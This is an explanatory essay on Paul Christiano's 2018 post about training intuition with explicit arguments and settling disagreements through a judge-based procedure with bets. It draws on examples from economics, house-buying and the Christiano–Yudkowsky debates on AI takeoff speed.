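# Paul Christiano's "Argument, intuition, and recursion": using explicit reasoning to train intuition and settle disagreements

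## The problem the post addresses and how it was received

*Argument, intuition, and recursion* is a post by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. It was published on 5 March 2018 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well and the future of AI. The post concerns questions that nobody can settle by proof or experiment, such as what a carbon tax would do over thirty years or what machines will be able to do by then. Christiano asks what people are doing when they argue about such questions, if logic cannot decide them and there is no way to check intuitions against what happens.

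Some evidence about policy and the future exists, but it comes slowly. Christiano remarks that people see only one year of the future per year, and that policy experiments can be very expensive. He thinks "rationalists", as many of the forum's members call themselves, could add something here, provided they first say what their method is. The post's opening sentence refers to mathematicians, but for a while Christiano had changed the word to "philosophers". After a commenter replied with a disapproving emoticon, he changed it back, saying that philosophers only sometimes answer clean questions by formal argument.

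Christiano's answer is that explicit arguments can replace some of the missing feedback. A person who works through an argument step by step will often reach a conclusion that differs from their first hunch, and they can learn from the difference. After enough corrections, their hunches come closer to the conclusions a long argument would reach, with much less effort. They can then use these better hunches to judge the steps of harder arguments, and learn from those results in turn. Christiano also adapts this process for two people who disagree, by having each predict what a third person will eventually conclude. The process draws out more of what follows from the facts and assumptions a person already holds, without adding new facts about the world. It depends on the worked-out argument usually being a better guide than the hunch it replaces.

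Christiano has in mind questions like this one from his own field: how long would it take to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour obsolete? Nobody can run that transition in advance to find out. In a later interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed one to five years. He thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, would see a good chance of it taking only one month.

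Part of Christiano's argument rested on data. He told Filan that the cost of getting a given result from an AI system halves in roughly a year, and that once AI systems do the work of human researchers, running twice as many of them becomes more like having twice as many people. Bottlenecks would offset some of the gain. He gave no figure for how much, saying only that there did not seem to be enough of them to prevent very large effects very quickly. That part of the argument rested on judgement, and the 2018 post is about what makes such judgements reliable, to the extent that they are.

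### Four terms and a house

Suppose a couple walk through a house for sale and feel at once that the asking price is too high. That feeling is an *intuition*, a fast judgement made without spelling out the reasons. In Christiano's account, a person can also train an intuition to predict the conclusion that a longer argument would reach.

At home the couple write out an *explicit argument*, which is reasoning in steps that they can examine separately. To decide whether the house is worth the price, they need to know what a new roof would cost, how long they expect to stay, and how much rent they would otherwise pay. Each of these is a *subquestion*, a simpler question they need to answer before they can answer the larger one. They have no quote from a roofer, so they guess the cost. The argument therefore includes intuitions, which is normal because nobody can work out every subquestion in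 full. When they add everything up, the house turns out to be a fair buy after all.

They will now remember that the house on Mill Lane is worth the money. This is a *cached belief*, a stored answer to one particular question, and it is of little use once they have stopped thinking about that house. They may also work out why their first feeling misled them. Perhaps a shabby kitchen lowers their estimate of a house by far more than a new kitchen costs. If they absorb that lesson, their first guesses about the next twenty houses will be better.

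In *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, Christiano describes a cached belief as just a very specific kind of intuition and says that people seldom meet exactly the same question twice. His example is takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A single stored answer would not help him much. Instead, he has a cluster of intuitions that produce answers to a hundred variants of the question.

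This kind of learning is odd because the couple hunting for a house will buy only one and never find out how they would have fared in the others. Experience can correct their sense of value at most once, and every other correction comes from their own arithmetic. If the arithmetic leaves out something large, such as the river at the bottom of the garden, practice will train their intuition to leave it out too. Christiano accepts that intuitions trained on real outcomes are more accurate, and says that anyone who can observe enough outcomes should learn from those instead. His method is for people who can't, or who have some data and want to get more out of it.

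### Christiano in 2018, and an earlier post

In 2017, Christiano completed a PhD in learning theory, which studies how programs can generalise from examples. According to Filan, he then went to OpenAI to research alignment and eventually ran its language model alignment team. His training shows in how he writes about human judgement. He treats an intuition as a predictor that can be improved by correcting its errors, with the improvement carrying over from one case to others.

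Christiano was also working on a scheme for training AI systems with a similar structure, in which a limited reasoner answers a hard question by consulting many copies of itself on the parts. People in the field were debating that scheme in the same months. On 19 May, the MIRI blog published a critique of it that included Christiano's replies (MIRI, 2018). The critique was a barely edited version of a summary its author had written on 16 March, eleven days after Christiano's post went up.

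Christiano says that the post resembles "one or two" of his previous posts, and links to five, numbered but without titles. One of them may be *The monkey and the machine* (Christiano, 2017), which he had published on his blog, The Sideways View, on 19 February of the previous year. In it he offered what he called a dual process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic part and a slow, deliberate one. He presented it as a simple working model of his own brain and said that he had found it extremely useful.

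Four days later, the user ProofOfLogic (2017) linked to the piece on LessWrong, where it received one comment. The commenter said Christiano used analogies from machine learning to describe how brains work. The commenter particularly liked the idea that a brain learns its categories by trying to do well on a value function, a measure of how good a situation is, with feedback from its surroundings.

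*The monkey and the machine* and the 2018 post both treat quick judgement as the product of training, but this similarity isn't enough to establish that the former is among the five links. The posts also differ, if the commenter's summary is fair. In the 2017 post, the brain gets feedback from the environment, whereas the 2018 post asks how to improve in subjects where the environment provides almost no feedback.

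### The evidence, and what readers made of it

In a short disclaimer section of *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, Christiano says that his account of the loop partly describes how he actually reasons and partly gives his view of how people should reason. The framework has helped him think about his own thinking, but he cannot offer much empirical evidence that it works well, and he asks readers to treat all of it with some skepticism. He adds that demonstrating the benefit of even an excellent method would be "a massive scientific project".

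That last point seems right. To test the method, someone would have to train a group of people by argument and then compare the accuracy of their judgements with that of an untrained group. The questions the method is meant for would take decades to resolve. Researchers could use questions that resolve within a year, but people can learn from outcomes directly on those, so success there would be only indirect evidence.

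Christiano describes his own reasoning first-hand, though people often misjudge why they believe what they believe. His advice to others is less well supported, because it rests on that description, an imagined economist whose progress he traces, and the general plausibility of the idea. His procedure for two people who disagree has even less support, since he mentions no pair who have used it.

Readers liked the post anyway. LessWrong's editors curated it, meaning they featured it for the site's readers, and the editor who did so looked forward to working its models into their own habits of thought. The post came up again almost two years later, in the site's first annual review. *The LessWrong 2018 Review*, which announced the review, gave users until 1 December 2019 to nominate posts from 2018, until the end of that month to review them, and until 7 January 2020 to vote. Posts needed at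 least two nominations to go forward. The organisers wanted to give writers better long-term feedback and planned to make a book out of the best work.

According to *2018 Review*, the results the organisers published in January 2020, 59 of the 430 eligible voters took part, and they voted on 75 posts. Christiano's post did not make the top 15 or either of the separate lists of the best posts about AI and the best posts on other subjects. Another of his 2018 posts, on the arguments for a fast takeoff, came fourth overall.

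The ranking is rough. A typical post received votes from 17 people, and moderately strong votes from two or three of them could move it by about ten places. Christiano's post, like every other, received at least five positive votes. It also received at least one negative vote, as did all but one of the others. Little else can be concluded from the vote, which did not test whether the method works.

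One reader wrote that improving intuition where feedback is scarce and slow is a central question of rationality. This reader had not seen the problem modelled quite this way before and still thought about some of the ideas regularly. Another had got a lot of value from posts that attempt a fairly complete model of good reasoning, and counted this among them. That reader did not fully agree with Christiano's model but was glad to have it available. A third called the post a "nice foundation" and thought it was good that it clearly did not exhaust the question. They all praised the post's account of reasoning, but none reported sitting down with an opponent and a third person to try its procedure for settling disagreements. A LessWrong user's November 2019 request for literature on resolving technical disagreements does link to the post.

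## How to train intuition with explicit arguments

Christiano's procedure for one person begins with a question, Q, that is too big to answer directly. He describes it in a few paragraphs of *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, which come down to these steps:

1. Make a quick guess at Q and write it down.
2. Split Q into subquestions whose answers would settle it.
3. Answer each subquestion by intuition.
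4. Pick the subquestions that matter most and split those in the same way, again using intuition for the parts. Carry on for as long as it seems worthwhile.
5. Put the parts back together into an answer to Q.
6. Replace the cached belief about Q with the new answer.
7. Compare the new answer with the first guess. If they differ, correct the intuition that produced the guess.

Christiano doesn't mention writing the guess down, but it helps because people misremember what they used to think, and the last step is to compare the guess with the new belief. He says only that he updates his intuition when it turns out to differ from his new belief, not how deliberate this has to be.

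In his view, a naive description of reasoning stops at step 6, while "99% of the important stuff" happens in step 7. He didn't measure that figure, but it reflects how seldom people reuse a cached belief, while a better intuition helps with every related question. A bad lesson affects all those questions too. A couple who misjudged one house because of its shabby kitchen have only one example, so they would be wise to adjust their next guess a little and see whether the lesson holds.

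### The economist

Christiano's first example is an economist who wants to know what a tariff on steel would do to employment. At first they build the kind of model first-year students learn and calculate where supply and demand balance. After enough of these exercises, they can quickly guess the model's approximate result without calculating it.

This skill lets the economist take on harder questions. Real labour markets have frictions. For example, a car worker who loses a job because steel has become more expensive may take a year to find another. The economist can run through a dozen such complications, guess how each would affect the result, and see which ones change the conclusion. With practice, they begin to sense in advance which assumptions a simple model's conclusion depends on. That helps them build more robust models and design better experiments, whose results they can then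 learn to predict too.

Christiano says that the amount of simple economics underlying each judgement grows geometrically from round to round. As an invented example, suppose a first-round judgement sums up three simple models, and every later judgement rests on three from the round before. A second-round judgement then stands in for nine models, and a fifth-round judgement for 3^5 = 243. If the economist practises on fifty questions per round, they work out 150 models in the first round and make 150 quick judgements in each of the other four. Working out the fifty fifth-round questions in full would take 50 × 243 = 12,150 models. If the economist needed to answer only one of those questions, the training would save little or nothing.

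But all 243 models share their basic assumptions. Suppose each one puts the job losses from a tariff 1,000 too low because it ignores retaliation by other countries, and each also has its own random error, typically about 3,000 jobs. Averaging the 243 results mostly cancels the random errors, leaving about 3,000/√243, or roughly 190 jobs. The average is still 1,000 too low, and no amount of practice with these models will correct that. Other ways of combining results can make a shared error larger. For example, if three numbers are each 10% too high, their product is 33% too high.

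Something a little like this may have happened with the minimum wage. The model taught in first-year economics predicts that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, because employers hire fewer workers when workers cost more, and many empirical studies before the 1990s found the same. Then David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and nearby Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992, and their work upset the consensus. Economists still disagree. The Hoover Institution's *Minimum Wage Policy and Poverty* (2026) refers readers to an article in which the economist David Neumark argues that minimum wages reduce jobs almost everywhere, after accounting for city size.

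One commenter on Christiano's post quoted a policy analyst who had followed research on the minimum wage for almost twenty years. The analyst had strong intuitions about the effects of raising it in various settings, but could not say in advance how a given labour market would adjust. The commenter argued that people should expect to predict takeoff speed even less well, because there is much less direct evidence about it.

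That is a good reason to distrust the conclusions people reach by this method. It is a weaker reason to give up the training, because a trained guess is worth having if it is better than an untrained one, and the analyst had at least learned that the effect depends heavily on context. Questions with more data are also not always easier to answer. The effect of a minimum wage, for example, may be small and differ from town to town. But nobody has shown that takeoff speed is one of the easier questions, and it would be odd to assume that it is.

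### Chimpanzees and takeoff

The economist starts with a technique and applies it to larger and larger questions, whereas Christiano, when thinking about the future, usually starts with a large question and breaks it down. One such question is takeoff speed, on which he and Yudkowsky disagree. A subquestion is how much to infer from the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago and then became far more capable, very quickly by the standards of earlier evolution, so AI might make a similar leap.

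Christiano first answers this subquestion by intuition. If it seems important enough, he expands it by asking how far evolution was selecting for the abilities that changed so suddenly. *Takeoff speeds* (2018), published nine days before the post on intuition, gives his answer. He argues that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for making tools, doing science or building up culture. An individual gains little by passing knowledge to the next generation, however much the group gains. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for a long time. People who build AI will be trying to make it useful all along, so Christiano expects its usefulness to grow more smoothly.

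Someone who accepts this argument will come to believe that the chimpanzee case is weak evidence for a sudden takeoff. They may also become more careful with analogies in general. For example, a school's results in a new exam may leap in the first year it teaches for the exam, but that leap is a poor guide to next year's results at a school that has taught for it for decades.

This level can be broken down further. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later post that criticises Christiano's argument, splits it into two questions. Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? Will people keep finding and pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more useful? The post puts the probability of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second. The first question leads to another, which is why other animals have so little culture.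 The post assigns 40% to culture being of little use to animals given their other abilities, 45% to evolution not selecting for it directly, and 15% to it being too complex for them to acquire.

One argument for the 40% is that culture may become useful quite abruptly. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of copying lasts about ten links on average, and at 95% it lasts about twenty. So a small gain in memory or attention could have a large effect on how much a species accumulates, and a small gain in some ability of an AI system might too.

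Combining the answers was harder than splitting the question. One commenter thought a "no" to either of the two main questions was enough to defeat Christiano's argument, and calculated an 85% chance that he was wrong (1 − 0.5 × 0.3). Another thought a "yes" to the first question would instead support a fast takeoff. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions. The author had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, and explained that by the fourth level of argument there is little left to update on. At each level, people become less sure that they are arguing about the right thing and leave out more of the relevant considerations.

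This suggests a limit to step 4. If the person is more unsure about whether a subquestion matters than about its answer, expanding it further will do little to help answer Q. It may still be good practice if they expect to face other questions about evolution.

A commenter on Christiano's post used the chimpanzee question to illustrate a way to test such reasoning. Two people who approach the question differently would each describe their approach precisely, in terms general enough to apply to other questions. A third person, who knows neither approach, would collect cases with known outcomes, and they would then compare how many each approach predicted correctly. This would test the approaches against real outcomes without waiting twenty years.

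The commenter recognised that somebody would have to find a fair sample of cases, and people already disagree about what would be fair for AI takeoff. According to the research group AI Impacts, sudden jumps are rare in past technologies, which favours Christiano's view. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* answers that AI is different because an automatic training process does most of the detailed design and researchers understand little of what it produces, so they are more likely to overlook something important. Anyone who holds that view will give little weight to a test based on past technologies.

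### What changes in a person's judgement

Step 7 can change how much weight a person gives different sources. To make a quick judgement, Christiano weighs his own first impression, other people's views, rough arguments and analogies. He sets the weights partly by how well each source has predicted events, but largely by how well it predicts the results of arguments. In many contexts he relies heavily on the views of two people he calls Carl and Holden, because they have systematically anticipated what he came to think after looking into things in more detail.

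He also has explicit rules of thumb refined in this way. Some of them, which he calls "anti-fanaticism" heuristics, are meant to keep him from treating one consideration as so important that no amount of anything else could outweigh it. He admits that he can't state the principle simply or give a general argument for it, but he has a sense of when it applies. This makes the heuristic hard for anyone else to check, and a reader would have to acquire the same sense to use it.

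Unconscious judgement changes too. Christiano's clearest examples are mathematical. He can answer hard questions about the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, using intuitions he built almost entirely by practice. He thinks something basically similar happens with the economics of a very rapid AI takeoff, though the intuitions are less reliable and harder to observe. The comparison makes the takeoff case look somewhat stronger than it is, because a mathematician who guesses wrongly can usually find a proof or a calculation that shows the mistake, while nothing as firm can correct a guess about takeoff.

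All these trained judgements are useful before someone has worked through an argument and largely redundant afterwards. Christiano says that exploring the argument in enough detail would "screen off" the judgement, and Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains the term with a garden sprinkler. When the sprinkler is running, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows both facts should say 90%, just as if they had known only about the sprinkler:

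P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

A hunch trained on arguments matters only as a sign of where the argument will end, just as night matters only as a sign that the sprinkler may be on. Once the couple have priced the roof and compared the rent, they should rely on those calculations without averaging in their first feeling about the house.

In practice the screening is incomplete. Yudkowsky notes that people can seldom reduce an argument to pure mathematics, and that judging a step may require intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. Christiano thinks that exploring an argument in enough detail may often take too much computation to be feasible. A hunch therefore still carries some weight when parts of the argument remain unexamined, or when the hunch draws on experience that the argument leaves out, as a surveyor's would after seeing fifty roofs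 fail.

The method adds no facts, because the hunch only summarises an argument and the argument only works out what its premises imply. The results may still surprise the economist, as theorems surprise mathematicians.

The reviewer who called the post a "nice foundation" expected intuitive reasoning to have shortcuts, as logic and experiment do. For example, a child can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, or notice that they make 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The reviewer thought that a person might recognise two different arguments about the same question as valid and still be "almost completely at a loss" when trying to combine them.

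Christiano's steps build one answer from one set of subquestions, and he gives no rule for this situation. His weights help a little, since someone who has learned which kinds of argument tend to survive scrutiny can favour those. A second argument is still worth having, because one that doesn't use the first-year model could expose the mistake that all 243 models share.

### Where to start and how far to go

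Christiano recommends combining two approaches: building up from techniques and breaking down large questions. Breaking down keeps the effort on what matters to the original question, while building up improves the intuitions used to answer its parts. He finds breaking down particularly valuable in arguments with other people, but even there he thinks it is often quicker to digress and practise on subquestions that nobody has raised yet.

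Christiano's examples mostly involve "one step backups", in which a person looks one level below the question and immediately corrects their intuition. He chose these for simplicity and thinks that much bigger steps are often better. A small step takes little effort, but its answer still depends mainly on the intuitions the person is trying to improve, whereas a longer argument depends more on things they have worked out. He adds that his account gives people a reason to unpack arguments further than they otherwise would, because the work improves both the answer and their intuitions.

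Real outcomes still take priority where they exist, and Christiano remarks that they often exist in economics. Even a few can help a lot if they are used to correct the basic model on which later judgements are trained. If the economist studied several past tariffs and added retaliation to that model, the correction would carry through to every later judgement trained on it, as the error would have.

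### Whether arguments can stand in for experience

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to explore their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the environment offers reliable cues to what will happen and people have had a chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

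Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect a dangerous infection before the baby's blood test came back positive. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, however, experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein conclude that there are essentially no reliable cues to such events.

Takeoff speed looks no more promising. But a person using Christiano's method is learning to predict the conclusions of arguments, and that task can meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. An economist who guesses a model's result and then calculates it gets a clear answer within minutes, and can do so hundreds of times. By their standard, this should produce real skill at predicting models. Mathematicians get most of their feedback from arguments, and Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions with real expertise that includes them. Feedback from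 arguments can evidently replace feedback from the world when the arguments are as dependable as proofs.

Outside mathematics, someone can be good at predicting an argument but bad at predicting events. Kahneman and Klein describe financial analysts who may be skilled at judging a company's commercial prospects but not at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Neither the analysts nor observers can easily tell where the skill ends.

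With takeoff, even the feedback is doubtful. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, was at least trained on who actually won each game. An argument about chimpanzees ends in another judgement by the same person, who may have chosen and weighed the subquestions to suit their first guess. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Checking intuitions against arguments built from those same intuitions could also seem to confirm them when they are wrong. Kahneman and Klein also report that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, whatever its quality, so the agreement among 243 models with the same assumptions could make someone overconfident.

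One experiment they describe offers some support for learning from judgements alone. In 1970 a researcher named Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from the results of a personality test. He then fitted a statistical formula to each clinician's diagnoses, without using the correct answers. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to human inconsistency. People often judge the same case differently on different occasions, while a formula always gives the same answer. So a quick imitation can improve on the slower judgement it came from by removing the random part of the error, though it would still repeat any mistake that the clinician made every time. A person's trained intuition is less consistent than a formula, so it would probably capture only some of the gain.

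## How two people can settle a disagreement before a judge

Two people who have both trained their intuitions on arguments may still disagree, because they practised on different arguments. In the second half of *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, Christiano brings in a third person to help them. He calls the two disputants Alice and Bob and the third person Judy. Judy is the *judge*. She wants to learn the truth, and Alice and Bob try to predict what she will believe once she has examined the arguments. Alice or Bob can also play Judy's part. The procedure goes like this:

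1. Alice explains her answer to the main question in terms of her answers to simpler subquestions.
2. Bob says which of those answers he disputes. He and Alice make sure they mean the same thing by each subquestion, and that Judy does too. They exchange brief arguments, take account of each other's beliefs, and leave any remaining disagreement standing for now.
3. They pick the most significant disagreement and treat it in the same way.
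4. They carry on down until they have no significant disagreement about the parts, or the claim is so simple that Judy can assess it herself.
5. If they still disagree about that claim, Judy decides.
6. Whoever predicted her verdict badly corrects the intuition behind the prediction. Both reconsider how much to respect each other's opinion on questions of that kind.
7. They return to the main question and start again with their new intuitions.

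Suppose Judy is thinking of buying a house and asks two friends about the price. Alice thinks it is fair and Bob thinks it is too high, mainly because he expects Judy to need a new roof. Their disagreement about the roof comes down to one sentence about tile wear in the surveyor's report. Alice gives a 90% chance that Judy will think the wear is harmless after reading it, and Bob gives 30%. Judy reads the page and agrees with Alice.

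Bob now has some reason to think he interprets surveyors too pessimistically, which also affects how he takes their remarks on the damp and the wiring. On the next pass, the two deal with the roof in a minute, no longer disagree about the damp, and end up arguing about how long Judy will stay in the house.

### Why they don't argue everything out

Christiano thinks two people can settle an argument by tracing every disagreement to its source if they have similar intuitions but have come across different facts or arguments. If their intuitions differ on a great many questions, they can't hope to resolve more than a tiny fraction of them. If each question splits into five subquestions, for six levels, there are 5^6 = 15,625 end points. Alice and Bob would need about 2,600 hours to cover them all at ten minutes each. One pass of Christiano's procedure follows a single path to one end point.

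A commenter could not see how Christiano's approach differed from ordinary argument, in which people also use their disagreements to decide what to discuss next. Christiano revised his description of the usual approach to clarify that he meant an exhaustive search. He also explained that in the usual approach, people resolve each disagreement in turn and work out what it implies for the main question. He instead treats each resolved disagreement as an observation, which can refine an intuition or help decide between two conflicting ones.

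The roof matters more for what it shows about how Bob reads surveyors than for its cost. Settling the question of the roof saves time only if one bad intuition causes many of Bob's mistakes. If each mistake had its own cause, correcting one wouldn't help him correct the others, and he and Alice would again need 15,625 separate arguments.

### Convergence and mutual respect

Christiano describes two ways for Alice and Bob to reach agreement. One is *convergence*, in which they gradually absorb each other's intuitions. He warns that this could take as long as it took either of them to develop those intuitions, which for an expert may be years. Convergence would still be far quicker than exploring the whole tree.

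The other is *mutual respect*, which does not require them to understand each other's reasons. Christiano says that if they keep disagreeing significantly, the average of their views will do better than at least one of them, and often better than both. He gives no proof, but squared error provides a simple one. Let *a* and *b* be their forecasts that Judy will accept a claim, and let *y* be 1 if she accepts it and 0 if she doesn't. A forecaster's loss is the square of the distance between the forecast and *y*. Then:

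((a + b)/2 − y)² = ½(a − y)² + ½(b − y)² − (a − b)²/4

We can check this by setting u = a − y and v = b − y. The left side is (u² + 2uv + v²)/4. The right side is (2u² + 2v²)/4 − (u² − 2uv + v²)/4, which simplifies to the same expression.

The average forecast's loss is therefore the mean of the two losses minus (a − b)²/4. Unless the two forecasts are identical, this is smaller than the mean, and so smaller than the larger of the two losses. Alice's forecast of 0.9 for the roof has a loss of 0.01, and Bob's forecast of 0.3 has a loss of 0.49. Their average, 0.6, has a loss of 0.16, which is smaller than Bob's but larger than Alice's.

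Now suppose they give the same two forecasts for another claim, and Judy rejects it. Alice loses 0.81, Bob 0.09 and the average 0.36. Over both claims, Alice has lost 0.82, Bob 0.58 and the average 0.52. The average beats both of them here because Alice was closer on the first claim and Bob was closer on the second.

If Alice really believes her 0.9, she expects to beat Bob by (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 per claim, while Bob expects to beat her by the same amount. After enough verdicts, at least one of them will have done worse than they expected. Christiano concludes that two good Bayesians, people who revise their beliefs in proportion to the evidence, can't go on disagreeing significantly for long, even if they distrust each other completely. If they are stubborn or bad at this, Judy can decide for herself how much weight to give each view. She might decide that Alice is usually right and Bob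 should defer to Alice more, or that the midpoint of their estimates is better than either one.

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior probabilities must agree about an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Christiano doesn't assume shared priors or common knowledge that both people are rational, because the two people can turn any disagreement into a prediction about Judy. But they reach only approximate agreement, after many rounds, about what Judy will believe.

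### Adding bets

Christiano thinks the procedure would sometimes work better with betting, although betting adds significant complications. *Of arguments and wagers*, which he wrote in 2014 and posted to LessWrong in 2020, describes how betting could work when Judy has much less time and knowledge than the other two.

In the simplest case, Judy asks Alice and Bob each to bet $100 that she will end up agreeing with them. If either refuses, she treats the matter as settled without hearing the argument. If both accept, she hears the argument and decides, and the loser pays.

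Judy can learn more by asking what odds they would accept. Suppose each is willing to risk $200 to win $100, which makes sense if they think they have at least a two-thirds chance of convincing her. She can take both bets, collect $200 from the loser, pay $100 to the winner and keep $100.

People may accept silly odds on a few cents just to get Judy's attention, so she keeps raising the stakes. If Alice and Bob come to accept nearly the same odds, Judy can use those odds as her answer without hearing the argument. Otherwise, her profit from the gap between their odds eventually becomes large enough to pay for her time, and she takes the bets and hears the argument. That profit is the same whichever side she chooses, so it gives her no reason to favour either.

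The same process works for the parts of an argument. Alice might summarise a study, and Bob might reply that the study is too flawed to use. They bet on which statement Judy would find more helpful in the original argument, and she either accepts their odds or examines that point. She has to interpret each claim as she would have at the start, so Bob can't call an algorithm efficient and then win by revealing that the word has a technical meaning she didn't know.

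Over a long argument, Christiano would replace dollars with "attention points", each representing perhaps a minute of Judy's time. Anyone who runs out of points can make no more claims. With N similar claims, he suggests staking no more than 1/√N of the total pool on each, to limit the role of luck. For example, if Judy has 600 minutes and there are 100 claims, each stake can be up to 60 points. The stakes can total 6,000 minutes, ten times what she has, because most claims never reach her.

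The bets also give Alice and Bob a reason to settle their disagreement themselves. If each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning, Judy profits from the difference, so both would do better to consult an expert or look up the answer first.

The LessWrong user lionhearted (Sebastian Marshall) doubted that people would bet at the odds they believed in. Even if he were 99% sure, he would not offer 80 to 1, because the other person's willingness to bet against him would suggest he had made a mistake. This is less of a problem than it looks, because if Alice shortens her odds when Bob wants to bet, she is taking his opinion into account, as the procedure requires.

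Another user, cousin_it, objected that the final odds would depend on who was richer and could afford more risk. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of them is willing to risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If nobody who holds a given view can afford that, Judy has to risk her own attention, which she can do by giving each person a budget of minutes to bet with.

cousin_it also worried that, on anything more complicated than a yes-or-no question, Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy. Christiano agreed that the scheme only works if someone argues for the truth, and pointed out that two people who both want Judy to say "yes" can mislead her on a yes-or-no question too. He was relying on some experts wanting to argue for the truth because it is the truth. That is a large assumption about any dispute in which both sides have something to gain from the same mistake.

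### Where the procedure gets stuck

Bob may support his view with something he has seen, and Alice may suspect that he is mistaken or reporting only what suits him. Christiano says his procedure won't resolve this, so the outcome depends on what Judy is willing to believe.

A commenter described a similar problem with forgotten evidence. Someone may remember spending hours on a question and reaching a fair conclusion, but not what they read. If an opponent asks for their reasons, they may feel it is unfair to have to give up the conclusion or redo the research. Mutual respect helps a little, because Judy has a reason to give Bob's opinion some weight if his forgotten reading has made him good at predicting her verdicts on related questions. But on the question itself, she can examine only what he can reproduce.

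Arguments can also be circular. Alice might say that house prices in a street will rise because families are moving in, and that families are moving in because prices will rise. Christiano suggests giving each answer a depth, reducing it by one at every step, and using Judy's intuition when it reaches zero. If Alice's claim about prices starts at depth 2, her claim about families has depth 1. When she returns to prices, the depth is 0 and Judy gives her own guess. Christiano thinks people will rarely need this rule, because an argument that assumes its conclusion already looks weak.

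Judy may be a poor judge, and the procedure can at best draw out what follows from her own beliefs and standards of evidence. If she trusts horoscopes, Alice and Bob will get better at predicting what someone who trusts horoscopes would conclude. Christiano adds that the procedure suits a Judy who is trying to learn something, but may not be an effective way for Alice to force her to agree. He also admits that small disagreements about the parts could grow into large ones about the whole.

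Another commenter thought the method's weaknesses were clear in philosophy. Philosophers often argue from broad intuitions that they find hard to break down, and one of the philosophers may be so confused that some of what they say is nonsense. The way someone breaks a problem down can also introduce unexamined assumptions. For example, if Alice splits the question of what makes someone the same person over time into "Is it their body?" and "Is it their memories?", she has assumed that a single thing makes them the same person. The commenter preferred to try many simple models, set the disputed intuitions aside for a while, and look for ways to show that the disagreement was empty.

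Christiano replied that philosophy was a fine use for his approach, because "everything ends up being messy". That doesn't answer the point about hidden assumptions. Bob can dispute any of Alice's steps, including the way she divided the question, but he has to notice a hidden assumption before he can object to it. If Alice, Bob and the judge all share the assumption, nothing in the procedure will reveal it.

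### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published a transcript of an argument they had about takeoff speed in an online chat on the evening of 14 September. The transcript shows how two people who had thought about the question for years argued without Christiano's procedure. They had no judge, didn't work down from one subquestion to the next, and never started again from the top.

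In the hours before the chat, Yudkowsky had criticised Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* section by section. He thought Christiano treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it. In the chat, Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky what his view implied for the next few years. When they discussed Codex, OpenAI's coding model, Christiano expected its income to start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if it stagnated for five years or jumped massively in two.

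They also considered a bet on world output growing by 10% in a single year before any AI catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely, but Yudkowsky could not win until the catastrophe came. They stopped after two hours without agreeing on a bet.

Christiano's "main update" was about what Yudkowsky believed. He now understood that Yudkowsky did not really expect anyone to build a very profitable AI system out of nowhere, because regulation and general sluggishness would get in the way of the profits, even if someone could build one out of nowhere that ended the world. Yudkowsky thought he might understand Christiano's thesis better too, and criticized it further the next day. Neither reported changing his mind about takeoff.

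One reason may be that Yudkowsky and Christiano drew opposite lessons from the same events. According to *Analyzing disagreements*, a page on a personal wiki, Yudkowsky sees the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence for a fast takeoff, because a single project suddenly surpassed human players. Christiano sees it as evidence against one, because Go has little economic value and nobody had much incentive to reach that level sooner. Neither could persuade the other much by citing more events of this kind. A judge could at least have ruled on whether AlphaGo Zero was a fair precedent, and then on the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Bitcoin, which Yudkowsky also cited.

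The blogger Scott Alexander later did something like this in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). He wrote that Christiano had persuaded him not to give the comparison with chimpanzees too much weight. He also rejected one reply that Yudkowsky might make, that no AI could do two-thirds of the work in groundbreaking AI research without being able to do all of it. But neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had predicted Alexander's verdicts, so his verdicts were not evidence of whose intuitions were better. In an informal survey of readers, on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median went from 5 to 7.

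The two did find a disagreement that November, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it after finding from past papers that he had underestimated how often four correct answers out of six were enough for gold. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. He said Christiano's low number had probably pulled his considered view down a little, but he set that aside so they could compare their original estimates. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) lists their final probabilities as 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky.

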